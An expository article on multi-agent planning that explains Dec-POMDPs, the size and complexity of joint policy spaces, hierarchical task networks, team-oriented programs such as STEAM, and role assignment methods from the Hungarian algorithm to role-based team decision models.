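# Roles and task hierarchies in multi-agent planning, and how team organisation restricts the policy space

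## Teams, joint policies and the size of the search

In artificial intelligence, multi-agent planning means working out in advance how several agents, such as robots, vehicles or software programs, should act towards a shared goal. The agents usually see different parts of their surroundings and cannot tell each other everything they see. A planner therefore has to prepare each agent for every sequence of observations it might make, and the number of ways to do this for a whole team soon exceeds what any computer can search. Team organisation is one way to reduce this number. A designer or a learning algorithm divides the goal into subtasks, links them to roles and assigns agents to those roles. An agent assigned the role of scout, for example, then needs little more than a plan for scouting.

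A *role* is a position in a team that fixes which subtask its holder works on and which actions, information or rewards the holder considers. An *organisation* consists of the team's roles, the relations among them and the limits they place on each agent's decisions. Each limit rules out some plans, which makes the search smaller but may exclude the best plan. Weighing this gain against the loss requires a model that lets us count plans and assign each a value.

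### The model

Most of the theory uses the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Time runs in steps, and the agents cannot directly see the state of the world. At each step, every agent picks an action. Together, the actions earn the team one shared reward and move the world, partly by chance, to a new state. Each agent then receives its own observation. *Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs* (Oliehoek, Spaan and Vlassis, 2011) describes a setting in which a central planner knows the whole model beforehand and gives each agent its share of the finished plan. The agents then carry out their shares without further contact.

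Written as a tuple, a Dec-POMDP is ⟨I, S, {Aᵢ}, P, R, {Oᵢ}, Z, T, b₀⟩, where:

- I is the set of n agents, and S the set of states;
- Aᵢ is the set of actions open to agent i, and Oᵢ the set of observations it may receive;
- P(s′ | s, a) is the probability of moving from state s to state s′ when the agents take the joint action a;
- R(s, a) is the reward the team earns for taking joint action a in state s;
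- Z(o | a, s′) is the probability of the joint observation o, one part for each agent, once joint action a has led to s′;
- T is the horizon, meaning the number of steps, and b₀ gives the probability of each starting state.

Dec-Tiger, a standard test problem, is a very small example of this form. Two agents stand in a hallway with two doors. One door hides a tiger and the other a treasure, and at the start the tiger is equally likely to be behind either. Each agent can open the left door, open the right door or listen, and it hears the tiger on the left or on the right. If both listen, each hears the correct side with probability 0.85, independently of the other. Opening the treasure door together earns a larger reward than opening it alone. Opening the tiger's door brings a penalty, which is smaller if both agents open it.

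### Why each agent needs a policy over histories

An agent that has listened once and heard the tiger on the left should be 85 percent sure that it is there, and an agent that has heard the same thing twice should be about 97 percent sure. The agent's best action depends on everything it has heard, so its plan has to name an action for every possible history of observations. Such a plan is a *local policy*, and a set of local policies, one for each agent, is a *joint policy*. There are far fewer policies that use only the latest observation, but Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, warns that they can be arbitrarily worse than policies that use the history.

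A single agent that cannot observe the state directly can keep a *belief*, a probability for each state, instead of its full history. It updates the belief after every action and observation, and the belief contains all the information in the history that helps predict the future. In a team, the same update requires every agent's actions and observations, but during execution each agent knows only its own.

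In Dec-Tiger, an agent's belief about where the tiger is does not settle what it should do. Suppose both agents have listened twice and the first has heard the tiger on the left both times. It is 97 percent sure where the tiger is, but there is a 25.5 percent chance that its partner heard one sound from each side and considers both doors equally likely. Whether the first agent should open the right-hand door depends on what the partner will do, which depends on sounds the first agent never heard. If the partner's policy were already fixed, the first agent could include the partner's possible histories in its own belief and solve an ordinary single-agent problem, but the planner is choosing both policies at once.

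### Counting joint policies

Oliehoek and colleagues prove that every Dec-POMDP with a finite horizon has at least one optimal joint policy that is deterministic, meaning it involves no random choices. The planner can therefore ignore randomised policies and still find an optimal one. An agent that follows a deterministic rule can also work out its own past actions from its observations, so its policy only needs to map observation histories to actions. Over three steps of Dec-Tiger, an agent has 43 possible histories of actions and observations, but only seven of observations alone.

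The seven come from a tree. *Mixed Integer Linear Programming For Exact Finite-Horizon Planning In Decentralized Pomdps* (2007) draws a local policy as a tree with an action at each node and a branch for each observation. With two observations and three steps, the tree has 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 nodes. In general it has (|O|^T − 1)/(|O| − 1) nodes, where |O| is the number of observations. Each node can hold any of |A| actions, and each of the n agents has a tree of its own. If all agents have equally many actions and observations, the number of deterministic joint policies is

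|A|^( n(|O|^T − 1)/(|O| − 1) ).

The literature calls this growth doubly exponential because the horizon T appears in an exponent of an exponent. The numbers below are for two agents with two observations each.

| Steps (T) | Histories per agent | Joint policies with three actions | Joint policies with two actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 9 | 4 |
| 2 | 3 | 729 | 64 |
| 3 | 7 | 4,782,969 | 16,384 |
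| 4 | 15 | about 2.06 × 10^14 | about 1.07 × 10^9 |
| 5 | 31 | about 3.8 × 10^29 | about 4.6 × 10^18 |

A computer that evaluated a million joint policies a second would need five seconds for the three-step, three-action problem and six and a half years for the four-step problem.

### How hard the problem is

A large number of joint policies does not by itself make a problem hard, since an algorithm might skip nearly all of them. In *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013) show that the problem is hard in the worst case. They prove that deciding whether a given Dec-POMDP has a joint policy worth at least some target amount, with a horizon shorter than the number of states, is NEXP-complete for any fixed number of agents from two upwards. NEXP (nondeterministic exponential time) is the class of yes-or-no problems in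 which a computer can check a proposed solution in time exponential in the size of the problem's description. "Complete" means that the problem belongs to the class and is as hard as anything in it.

Their proof turns a tiling puzzle into a two-agent team problem. The puzzle asks whether square tiles of given types can fill a large grid so that neighbouring tiles match. In the team version, the environment picks two squares of the grid at random and reveals the position of one to each agent, one bit at a time. Each agent then names a tile, and the team loses a point if the two answers could not belong to one correct tiling. Neither agent knows which square the other saw, so the team can be sure of never losing only if both policies encode the same complete and correct tiling. A short, compactly described Dec-POMDP can represent a very large puzzle because the grid can have exponentially more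 squares than the Dec-POMDP has states.

No algorithm can therefore solve every Dec-POMDP in time polynomial in its size. This is proven and does not depend on whether P equals NP. Bernstein and colleagues add that the worst case probably takes doubly exponential time, but this is unproven. By comparison, planning for a single agent takes polynomial time if the agent sees the state. If the state is hidden, the problem is PSPACE-complete, and the known exact algorithms take exponential time. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) attributes the step from PSPACE to NEXP to the lack of a common belief, and notes that a channel making all observations public would reduce the problem to the centralised one. Finding a nearly optimal policy is also intractable in general, as Peralez, Delage and colleagues (2024) point out in *Optimally Solving Simultaneous-Move Dec-POMDPs*.

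### What solvers can do

Many problems are easier than these worst cases. Al-Husseini, Kochenderfer and Wray (2026), in *A Semi-Decentralized Approach to Multiagent Control*, ran the leading exact solver, recursive small-step multi-agent A-star, on a 12-core desktop processor. It solved Dec-Tiger in 1 second at horizon 8, 6 seconds at horizon 9 and 271 seconds at horizon 10, where the formula gives roughly 10^976 joint policies. The solver avoids listing these policies by fixing one agent's action after one history at a time, following the branches with the highest optimistic estimate, and merging histories when it can show that doing so loses no value. On BoxPushing, however, in which two robots can push small boxes alone or a large one together, the solver took 18 seconds at horizon 4 and ran out of its 16 gigabytes of memory at horizon 5.

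In the same tests, when the Dec-Tiger agents could share everything they heard, planning for horizon 10 took less than one second and the expected reward rose from 15.18 to 60.51. Plans are harder to find and earn less when agents hold separate information.

Peralez and colleagues reduce the computation in each planning step by choosing the agents' decision rules one agent at a time, although the agents will still act simultaneously. This loses no value and cuts the complexity of the central operation from doubly exponential to polynomial, but planning takes more steps.

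Approximate solvers can handle much longer horizons and larger problems, but with weaker guarantees. *Risk-seeking conservative policy iteration with agent-state based policies for Dec-POMDPs* (Sinha, Geist and Mahajan, 2026) reports results at horizons up to 2,000 for agents with only a few memory states. The method in *Scalable Solution Methods for Dec-POMDPs with Deterministic Dynamics* (You, Schutz and colleagues, 2025) is designed for benchmarks with millions of states and thousands of observations per agent, but it requires that only the starting state be random. Both methods improve one agent's policy at a time while holding the others fixed, and they stop when changing any single agent's policy brings no improvement.

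A team can get stuck with a joint policy that no single agent can improve, even when a better one exists. In a one-step example from Sinha and colleagues, each agent has two actions. The team earns 2 if both choose the first action, 6 if both choose the second, and −10 if they differ. Once both have settled on the first action, either agent switching alone would lower the team's payoff to −10, so the team stays at 2.

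### Which part of the formula a restriction shrinks

The effect of an organisational limit depends heavily on which term of the count it changes. Suppose each agent's role forbids one of the three actions. At four steps, the number of joint policies falls from about 2.06 × 10^14 to about 1.07 × 10^9, a factor of nearly 200,000. But this changes only the base of the power, from 3 to 2, so the count still grows doubly exponentially in T. With a fifth step, the two-action team has 4.6 × 10^18 joint policies, far more than the three-action team had at four.

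Shortening the horizon reduces the exponent. Going from four steps to three while keeping all three actions divides the number of joint policies by about 43 million. A team can rarely finish its job sooner, but it can make fewer decisions along the way, for instance by choosing actions that each last several steps.

The number of agents, n, is also in the exponent, but only as a multiplier. *The Curious Case of Exploding DecPOMDPs* (Karabulut and Braun, 2026) proposes that if agents are interchangeable, the planner can record how many follow each local policy without tracking which ones.

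The strictest restriction fixes every agent's behaviour within every role and leaves open only who takes which role. The formula then no longer applies, and the search is over a list of role assignments. Two agents who may each take either of two roles have four possible assignments, whatever the horizon. *Hybrid BDI-POMDP Framework for Multiagent Teaming* (Nair and Tambe, 2011) searches a restricted space of this kind and takes the rest of the policy from a human-written team plan. The list still grows quickly with the size of the team, and ten distinct agents with four roles have just over a million assignments. The search also stays this small only if the rest of the policy is fixed. Nair and Tambe prove that finding an optimal policy for allocating roles is, in general, NEXP-complete again.

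### Value loss, and why a smaller search can still win

The value V(π) of a joint policy π is the total reward the team can expect over the T steps if it follows π from the starting distribution b₀. Call the full policy space Π, and let Π′ be the part of it that an organisation allows. The *value loss* of the restriction is

max V(π) over Π − max V(π) over Π′.

The value loss cannot be negative. Every policy in Π′ is also in Π, so the best policy an organisation allows cannot be better than the unrestricted team's best policy. A restriction is *lossless* if its value loss is zero.

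Planners, however, seldom find the best policy in the space they search. The gap in value between the best joint policy overall and the one a planner returns is the value loss plus the planner's shortfall from the best policy in Π′. A restriction can reduce the shortfall by more than it adds to the value loss. In one hour on the four-step problem with three actions, the computer from the earlier example would examine about one joint policy in 57,000. With two actions, it would finish in 18 minutes and return the best policy that remains. The restricted team will probably end up with the better plan if the forbidden action mattered little, but the faster search is no help if that action was essential.

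Experiments support this, although they seldom separate the effect of restricting the policies from the effect of searching incompletely. Koops, Junges and Jansen (2024), in "Approximate Dec-POMDP Solving Using Multi-Agent A*", let each agent act only on its most recent observations and also prune the search. They reached horizons more than ten times as long as exact methods can handle. On BoxPushing with horizons up to 100, their policies came within 1 percent of an upper bound on the optimal value, so the restriction and the incomplete search together reduced the value by at most about 1 percent.

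Sinha and colleagues varied the size of the policy space by changing how many memory states each agent had. On Dec-Tiger at horizon 50, their method earned 71.64 with three memory states and 69.71 with four. Agents with four states can follow any three-state policy, so the best four-state policy must be at least as good as the best three-state one, and the lower score means that the search did less well in the larger space. The difference is small, though, and comes from the best of five starting points. At horizon 100 the order reversed, with 145.14 for three states and 152.04 for four.

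How much a restriction lowers a team's score depends more on the task than on how many policies it removes. On Dec-Tiger at horizon 100, policies with two memory states scored 120.30, compared with 170.91 for the method of Koops and colleagues. Policies with a single memory state, which leaves an agent only its latest observation, scored −123.01. On Mars Rovers, where rovers coordinate visits to scientific sites and the policy space is much larger, policies with a single memory state did about as well as those with three.

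## Breaking a team's goal into subtasks and attaching roles

A *plan hierarchy* is a tree that breaks the team's goal into subtasks and specifies the order and conditions that link them. An agent working on one subtask can ignore decisions that belong to the others, whereas the restrictions compared so far removed actions or memory regardless of what the agent was doing. Researchers first used such trees for a single planner that knows the state of the world, and later adapted them to teams whose members see different things.

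### Hierarchical task networks

Hierarchical task network (HTN) planning starts from a list of tasks to accomplish, whereas most other planning methods start from a desired final state. *Complexity Results for HTN Planning* (Erol, Hendler and Nau, 1994) formalises it. A *primitive task* is an action that an agent can carry out directly. A *compound task*, such as travelling to New York, has to be broken down first. A *task network* is a set of tasks with constraints, which may require that one task come before another, that a fact hold just before or after a task, or that a fact stay true between two tasks. A *method* pairs a compound task with a task network that would accomplish it. The same task can have several methods, such as flying, driving or taking the train.

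The planner picks a compound task, chooses one of its methods and replaces the task with the method's network, including its constraints. It repeats this until only primitive tasks remain. Then it looks for an order that satisfies every constraint and makes each action possible when its turn comes. If there is no such order, it goes back and tries other methods. *Hierarchical Task Network planning in the Goal Lifecycle* (2026) uses a simpler version in which the tasks form a sequence and the planner decomposes them in that order.

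An HTN planner accepts only plans it can reach by decomposition. Erol and colleagues give the example of a traveller who wants to be in New York but has no driving licence. A planner that accepts any sequence of actions leading to the goal might have the traveller learn to drive. The person writing the HTN methods can exclude this plan by allowing the driving method only for people who already have a licence. If there are no flights or trains, the HTN planner then finds no plan, although one exists. The methods therefore define the restricted policy space, and the value loss depends on how well their author foresaw what the task would need.

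Planning can still be hard when a hierarchy is given. Erol and colleagues prove that it is undecidable whether an HTN problem has a solution, meaning that no algorithm can answer correctly in every case. This holds even if each method contains at most two subtasks in a fixed order. The proof uses context-free grammars, which are sets of rules for generating strings of letters. No algorithm can always tell whether two such grammars have a string in common. In the planning problem, methods represent the rules and primitive tasks represent the letters. Whenever the first grammar's tasks produce a letter, the second grammar's tasks must consume the same letter before the first can continue. A plan therefore exists exactly when the two grammars have a string in common.

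The proof depends on interleaving the steps of two compound tasks that can be expanded without limit. In planning without a hierarchy, a shortest plan never visits the same state twice, so with finitely many states there are only finitely many plans to check. This argument fails for hierarchical planning because a compound task may require the agent to pass through the same state many times. The question becomes decidable again if the planner may also insert actions that no method calls for, even though this enlarges the space of plans.

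Limits on how subtasks can interact make the problem easier. Erol and colleagues obtain these results for problems without variables, where PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory:

| Limit on the hierarchy | Difficulty of deciding whether a plan exists |
|---|---|
| None | Undecidable |
| No task can recur within its own decomposition | Decidable |
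| All tasks in every network have a fixed order | PSPACE-hard, solvable in exponential time |
| Each network has at most one compound task, in a fixed position relative to the rest | PSPACE-complete |
| Primitive tasks only | NP-complete |
| Primitive tasks only, in a fixed order | Solvable in polynomial time |

A team that plans for a fixed number of steps avoids undecidability because it has only finitely many plans to consider. Planning is still much harder when the steps of different subtasks are interleaved than when the team can finish the subtasks one after another.

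### Team-oriented programs

An HTN sets out what has to be done but not who does it. A *team-oriented program* also assigns the work. Nair and Tambe describe it as an organisation tree of teams and roles, a plan tree, and an assignment of roles to sub-plans. Separate software, called the interpreter, handles the communication that coordinates the agents.

The main example is a team of helicopters that must carry cargo from point X to point Y through enemy territory. The three possible routes differ in length and danger. Scouts fly ahead, and once they have cleared a route, the transports can follow it safely. Enemy fire may bring down a scout, though larger groups of scouts are safer. The transports waiting at X may not see that a scout has crashed or that a route is clear.

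The organisation tree has the Task Force at the top. Below it are a Transport Team and a Scouting Team, and the Scouting Team consists of sub-teams A, B and C, one for each route. The plan tree is as follows:

| Sub-plan | Belongs to | Team | Link to other sub-plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Execute Mission | – | Task Force | – |
| Do Scouting | Execute Mission | Task Force | Must end before Do Transport and Remaining Scouts begin |
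| Wait At Base | Do Scouting | Transport Team | AND with Scout Routes |
| Scout Routes | Do Scouting | Scouting Team | AND with Wait At Base |
| Scout Route 1, 2 and 3 | Scout Routes | Sub-teams A, B and C | OR with each other |
| Do Transport | Execute Mission | Transport Team | Runs alongside Remaining Scouts |
| Remaining Scouts | Execute Mission | Scouting Team | Runs alongside Do Transport |

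Sub-plans joined by AND must all succeed for their parent to succeed, and the parent fails if any of them fails. If they are joined by OR, the parent succeeds if at least one of them does and fails only if they all fail.

The program leaves the agents few choices. A scout can only move forward along its route. A transport can choose a cleared route, move forward or join a scouting sub-team, and the program specifies when it should do each. The main open question is how many helicopters should take each role.

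Every plan in the tree has conditions for starting and ending. Execute Mission starts when the Task Force mutually believes that it is at X. *Mutual belief* means that every agent believes something, believes that the others believe it, and so on without end. No program can check an endless series, so Nair and Tambe require only that each agent believes that all the others believe it.

A plan can end because the team has achieved it, because it has become unachievable or because it has become irrelevant. Execute Mission is achieved when scouting and transport have both succeeded and either time has run out or no surviving scout is still on its way to Y. It is unachievable if scouting fails, or if transport fails and no surviving scout is still on its way. The remaining scouts matter because each one that reaches Y earns the team 5 points, compared with 75 for each transport, even after the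 last transport is gone.

If no transport is left alive, Scout Routes becomes irrelevant and the scouts stop, since nobody would use the route they cleared. Execute Mission has no such condition. Scout Route 1 succeeds when a member of sub-team A reaches Y, and it becomes unachievable if the whole sub-team is lost or time runs out.

### Keeping agents in the same subtask

Each agent has its own copy of the program and chooses its current plan by comparing its beliefs with these conditions. Agents that have observed different things can therefore choose different plans. If only one transport notices that a scout has reached Y, it may set off while the others stay at X.

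Tambe's *Towards Flexible Teamwork* reports that failures of this kind were common in military training simulations in 1995 and 1996. In one, the commander of a helicopter company broke off a fight and flew home without telling the others, who stayed at the battle position. In another, the only scout crashed into a hillside, and the rest of the company waited indefinitely for its report. At first, the developers added a special instruction for each failure, but they could do this only after it had occurred, and the instructions were hard to reuse in other settings.

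A more general remedy came from the theory of *joint intentions*, which Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque developed. A team has a joint commitment to a task if three things hold:

- The members mutually believe that they have not yet completed the task.
- They mutually know that they all want to complete it.
- They mutually believe that each of them will keep to the goal until they all mutually know that it is achieved, unachievable or irrelevant.

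An agent that privately discovers the task has ended may stop working on it, but must then tell the team. Under this rule, the commander in the first failure would have had to tell the company before flying home.

Tambe built this duty into STEAM ("a Shell for Teamwork"), a program with about 300 domain-independent rules. To start a subtask, the team leader broadcasts a request, and work begins once the members have confirmed one after another. Each agent also keeps a record of what the team mutually believes, separate from its private beliefs. When a private belief meets one of the subtask's ending conditions and is missing from this record, the agent broadcasts it. The team members then update their records and leave the subtask together.

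The message can include information that the next subtask requires. For example, a pilot who sees enemy tanks ends the current flight plan and sends the tanks' position and direction so that the company can avoid them. If the subtask belongs to a sub-team, only that sub-team needs the message. The other agents need to know whether the sub-team intends to do its part, but not how it will do it.

STEAM also records how a team's plan depends on its roles. When helicopters fly in formation, for example, they all depend on the leader. If the leader crashes, the others infer that the plan has failed and look for a replacement leader.

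This arrangement excludes a large number of joint policies in which each agent would change subtasks on the strength of its private history. In return, the agents have to send messages, which cost time and may reveal their position to an enemy. STEAM therefore weighs each message. Let τ be the probability that the teammates do not already know that the subtask has ended, C_mt the cost of the confusion if they do not, and C_c the cost of the message. If ending the subtask is worth B, sending the message gives an expected value of B − C_c, and silence gives B − τC_mt. The agent sends the message if

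τC_mt > C_c.

Pilots flying in good visibility do not announce that they have passed a waypoint, since the other pilots have probably noticed and little would go wrong if they had not. They do report enemy tanks, even though the others have probably seen them too, because a missed warning could be disastrous.

An agent may also be unsure whether what it has seen ends the subtask. If δ is the probability that it does and C_n is the penalty for a false alarm, the agent sends the message when δτC_mt > C_c + (1 − δ)C_n. When the penalty is too high, it can instead report only that the subtask is under threat.

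The rule is an approximation, because STEAM rates the probabilities only as low, medium or high and considers one message at a time. *Conflicts in teamwork* (Tambe, Bowring and colleagues, 2005) compares the rule with optimal communication, using a model closely related to the Dec-POMDP. It finds that STEAM tends to send unnecessary messages when agents can observe little and each message carries a large penalty. The paper also reports that finding the optimal policy is hard, since planning remains NEXP-complete when messages carry a penalty, unless each agent can already see the whole state.

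Lesser, Decker and colleagues (2004), in *Evolution of the GPGP/TÆMS Domain-Independent Coordination Framework*, describe a coordination framework for agents with more goals than they have time for. TÆMS is a language for describing task trees in which tasks can succeed to different degrees, so a task's quality is calculated from that of its subtasks with functions such as minimum or maximum instead of AND and OR. One task can enable, disable, help or hinder another, and tasks can compete for resources. In GPGP, short for generalised partial global planning, each agent makes its own schedule. Where its tasks affect those of other agents, it exchanges commitments with them, for example to deliver a result by a certain time. STEAM is designed mainly to keep a team together in a joint plan, whereas GPGP is designed to maximise the total value of what the agents get done, so they may drop less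 valuable goals. The agents revise their schedules as they go, and Lesser and colleagues accept that the result is only approximately optimal. Decker and Lesser (1995), in *Designing a Family of Coordination Algorithms*, had already made GPGP a set of separate mechanisms because no single one works best in every environment.

### Splitting the decision model along the plan tree

A plan tree can also divide the Dec-POMDP into smaller models. Nair and Tambe call two parallel sub-plans *independent* if the agents in one cannot affect the states, observations or rewards of the other. Each sub-plan then has a model of its own, and the two combine as follows:

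- P(s′ | s, a) = P₁(s₁′ | s₁, a₁) × P₂(s₂′ | s₂, a₂)
- Z(o | a, s′) = Z₁(o₁ | a₁, s₁′) × Z₂(o₂ | a₂, s₂′)
- R(s, a) = R₁(s₁, a₁) + R₂(s₂, a₂)

The subscripts 1 and 2 refer to the two sub-plans. Probabilities multiply because the parts develop separately, and rewards add because each part contributes its own share.

If the parts of a task are independent, a planner can find the best policy for each part and combine them without losing any value. For example, if two pairs of agents plan for three steps, and each agent has three actions and two observations, the four agents together have about 2.3 × 10^13 joint policies. Each pair has 4,782,969, so a planner that treats the pairs separately considers fewer than 10 million.

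When sub-plans run one after the other, each sub-plan's model applies only until that sub-plan ends. The end states of the first sub-plan are the start states of the second. Each model covers fewer steps, so a pair of agents that would have about 10^60 joint policies over six steps has fewer than 5 million over three. The planner has to solve the second sub-plan for every situation in which the first might end, so splitting the plan saves the most computation when there are few such situations.

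Nair and Tambe keep their number small by discarding details that the next part does not use. Once scouting is over, the transport plan depends only on which route is clear and how many transports are left, so it can ignore which scout crashed and when. Discarding such details loses nothing if they do not affect later decisions. The method also requires the agents to agree on when the first part has ended, which is the interpreter's role.

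Nair and Tambe give a recursive procedure for deciding how far to split:

1. Start with the plan at the top of the tree.
2. If the plan has no sub-plans, or if its sub-plans are neither independent nor sequential, build a single model for the whole plan.
3. Otherwise, apply the procedure to each sub-plan and combine the resulting models by the rules above.

The procedure still requires people to build the individual models and supply the probabilities and rewards, from their own knowledge or from simulations.

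In the helicopter mission, Execute Mission splits into Do Scouting, followed by Do Transport and Remaining Scouts in parallel. Do Scouting cannot be split further because the three routes affect each other, even though each has its own sub-team and a helicopter on one route cannot see those on the others. The transports at X watch all three routes and can become scouts on any of them. A transport that replaces a lost scout on route 1 is no longer available for route 2, so a crash on one route changes what is likely to happen on another. The routes are also joined by an OR link, so scouting ends for everyone once one route is clear. One model therefore has to cover all the scouts and the waiting transports.

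### Where decomposition breaks down

Subtasks that look separate in the tree may depend on the same resource. Lesser and colleagues describe an aircraft maintenance system in which one crew cannot refuel an aircraft while another is rearming it. Each crew's schedule may work by itself, but the crews cannot carry out both schedules if these two jobs overlap. Tambe reports a less predictable case, in which two helicopter companies accidentally used the same radio channels. Interference blocked one commander's first message, and that commander's company never got started.

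Steenhuisen, de Weerdt and Witteveen, in *Enabling Agility through Coordinating Temporally Constrained Planning Agents*, raise the same problem for crisis response, where agents that plan separately may produce plans they cannot carry out together. One solution is to agree on constraints before planning. *Distributed Planning in Hierarchical Factored MDPs* (2013) instead proposes coordinating the local planners during planning, since local plans based on contradictory assumptions are unlikely to succeed together. This approach is meant for subsystems that interact only weakly, a less demanding condition than full independence.

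Agents can also undo each other's work. One robot may clear the top of a block so that it can move the block, and another may then put something back on top. An HTN can prevent this with a constraint that the block must stay clear until the first robot has moved it, but the planner can then no longer treat the two robots' subtasks separately. STEAM deals with a related problem, in which agents interfere with each other by pursuing the same goal in different ways. It requires the whole team to agree on each joint step before starting it.

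A third problem arises when a plan looks sound at a high level but cannot be carried out in detail. In one of Tambe's simulations, a company's orders were to wait while scouts examined the battle position, but nobody was assigned to scout, so the company reached the waiting point and stayed there. If a planner finds such a gap only after working out most of the details, it has to backtrack and may have wasted much of its search.

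Planners can reduce this waste by summarising beforehand what each high-level step requires and what it may change, so that they can discard some unworkable combinations without expanding them. Clement (2002), in *Abstract Reasoning for Multiagent Coordination and Planning*, studied such high-level reasoning for agents that share limited resources. *Addendum to: Summary Information for Reasoning About Hierarchical Plans* (2017) presents algorithms that extract these summaries from a library of plans, and notes that even weak summaries can greatly reduce backtracking.

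### Choosing the tree during planning

In team-oriented programs, people write the plan tree before the search for a good assignment begins, and no assignment can make up for a poor tree. Some recent planners choose the subtasks and the agents together.

In *A Task and Motion Planning Framework Using Iteratively Deepened AND/OR Graph Networks* (2025), robots have to reach objects in cluttered spaces. The number of other objects they will have to move is not known beforehand, and there are usually several ways to clear a path. The planner compares these options as it allocates the work, looking for a division with as few subtasks as possible.

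*HECTOR* (2026) describes a planner for fleets of different kinds of robots that divides tasks and forms teams in the same search. It defines a team only by the number of robots of each type, and assigns one more task to one team at each step. It does not need the single large model that many earlier methods built by combining the models of all the robots. Such a planner can avoid dividing the work in ways that the available robots would carry out badly, but it has to search over both the divisions and the teams.

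Plans can also change after the agents have started. *Formalisms for Robotic Mission Specification and Execution* (2026) describes systems in which a planner prepares the whole hierarchy beforehand and local supervisors carry out parts of it. When something fails, a supervisor first tries to repair its own part, which reduces the need for communication. In *HTN-Orchestrate* (2026), a language model writes the decompositions during execution and rebuilds the task network if they fail. *Hierarchical LLM-Based Multi-Agent Framework with Prompt Optimization for Multi-Robot Task Planning* (2026) uses language models to divide the work and a classical planner to produce and check the detailed plans. When the methods are written during execution, nobody can determine the restricted policy space in advance, so the value lost by restricting it is also unknown.

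## Deciding which agents fill which roles

A plan hierarchy divides a team's work but may not specify who does each part. That is decided by the *role assignment*, which sets which agent, or how many agents, fill each role. If a planner knows beforehand how well each agent would perform in each role, it can find the best assignment quickly, even for a large team. The problem is much harder when agents can fail, change roles and miss what happens to one another, because the value of an assignment then depends on what the team does afterwards.

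### Assignment with known costs

In the simplest case there are as many agents as roles, each agent takes one role, and the cost of filling a role depends only on the agent that fills it. Finding the assignment with the lowest total cost is the *linear assignment problem*. Suppose three robots would need the following numbers of minutes for three jobs:

| | Scouting | Carrying | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
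| Robot A | 1 | 3 | 8 |
| Robot B | 2 | 10 | 6 |
| Robot C | 6 | 11 | 9 |

A greedy planner picks the remaining agent-role pair that takes the least time at each step. It sends A to scout for 1 minute, then gives B the repair job for 6 minutes, which leaves C to carry for 11 minutes, for a total of 18. The lowest possible total is 14, with A carrying, B scouting and C doing the repair. The greedy planner's mistake was sending A to scout, because A is only one minute faster than B at scouting but at least seven minutes faster than the others at carrying.

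A planner can show that 14 is the minimum without trying all six assignments. Every assignment uses exactly one entry from each row, so subtracting a number from a whole row lowers every total by that number and leaves their ranking unchanged. The same is true of columns. Subtracting 1, 2 and 6 from the three rows, and then 2 and 3 from the second and third columns, gives this table:

| | Scouting | Carrying | Repair |
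|---|---|---|---|
| Robot A | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Robot B | 0 | 6 | 1 |
| Robot C | 0 | 3 | 0 |

The subtractions add up to 14 and leave no negative entries, so no assignment can total less than 14. The assignment above uses only zeros, so it totals exactly 14. The *Hungarian method*, a standard algorithm for the problem, works this way. If the zeros do not yet allow a complete assignment, it keeps adjusting the rows and columns until they do. Its running time grows with the cube of the number of agents. For 20 agents the cube is 8,000, whereas there are about 2.4 × 10^18 possible assignments.

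A team may need the earliest finish rather than the lowest total time. If the three robots start together and work at the same time, the assignment with a total of 14 minutes finishes after 9, when C completes the repair. With C scouting, A carrying and B doing the repair, the total rises to 15 minutes but the team finishes after 6. A planner can also find the earliest finish in polynomial time. It only has to try the times in the table as limits, each time crossing out every entry above the limit and checking whether a complete assignment remains.

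### Groups, dependencies and auctions

These methods stop working when the value of one choice depends on others. Suppose each role needs a driver and a medic, and only some combinations of driver, medic and role are workable. Even deciding whether the team can fill every role is then NP-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm can solve it unless P equals NP.

Tasks that have to wait for other tasks cause a similar difficulty, because the planner must choose an order as well as an assignment. Finding the schedule that finishes earliest is NP-hard even if all agents are identical and every task takes one time step, provided that the number of agents can vary from problem to problem. *MDGAM-Based Cooperative Task Scheduling for Communication-Constrained Distributed Multi-Agent Systems* (Wang, Huang and Shen, 2026) describes another NP-hard case, in which robots with different capabilities must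 each visit a series of tasks, reach each task within its time window and return to base by a deadline. Whether a robot can do a task therefore depends on which tasks it did before.

Many teams use auctions instead of searching for the exact optimum. Each agent bids for roles or tasks based on its own estimate of the time or other resources they would take, which spreads the computation across the team. An auction can still produce a poor assignment. If the three robots bid for scouting, carrying and repair in that order, and the lowest bid wins each time, A scouts, B carries and C repairs. The total is 20 minutes, worse than the greedy planner's 18.

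Agents in a *combinatorial auction* bid for sets of roles, so a bid can reflect how well the roles fit together. Nair and Tambe credit Luke Hunsberger and Barbara Grosz with proposing these auctions for role assignment. Choosing the best combination of bids is NP-hard.

An auction can also run without an auctioneer. Wang and colleagues describe one such method, the consensus-based bundle algorithm, in which each robot builds a list of tasks by bidding and then exchanges messages with the others to settle conflicting claims. Robots that move in and out of radio range have to replan and exchange messages repeatedly. Wang and colleagues instead trained a neural network that chooses a robot's next task and generates its messages. On medium-sized problems with an intermediate radio range, robots using the network completed about 4 percent more tasks than with either of two other methods.

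All of these methods need a cost or value for an agent in a role, or for a set of tasks. In the helicopter mission, this number is not available beforehand, because a transport's value depends on whether the scouts survive, which route they clear and whether the transports notice that it is clear. Nair and Tambe argue that earlier role assignment methods did not account for such future events.

### Roles as part of the decision model

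To compare assignments under uncertainty, Nair and Tambe add a set of roles, RL, to a model equivalent to the Dec-POMDP. They call the result a role-based multiagent team decision problem, or RMTDP. Each agent i has two kinds of action:

- *Role-taking actions*, Υᵢ, with one action for each role that the agent may try to take.
- *Role-execution actions*, Φᵢ, which consist of a separate set Φᵢᵣ for each role r. An agent in role r can carry out only the actions in Φᵢᵣ.

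The state includes every agent's current role. An agent can observe its own role but may not know the others' roles. Its local policy maps each observation history to either a role-taking action or a role-execution action. A joint policy therefore consists of a role-taking policy for the team and a role-execution policy.

The helicopter mission has four roles: transport, scout on route 1, scout on route 2 and scout on route 3. A transport can become a scout, but not the reverse. In Nair and Tambe's example rewards, the team loses 10 points for each change of role and 50 for each helicopter lost, and gains 75 for each transport that arrives.

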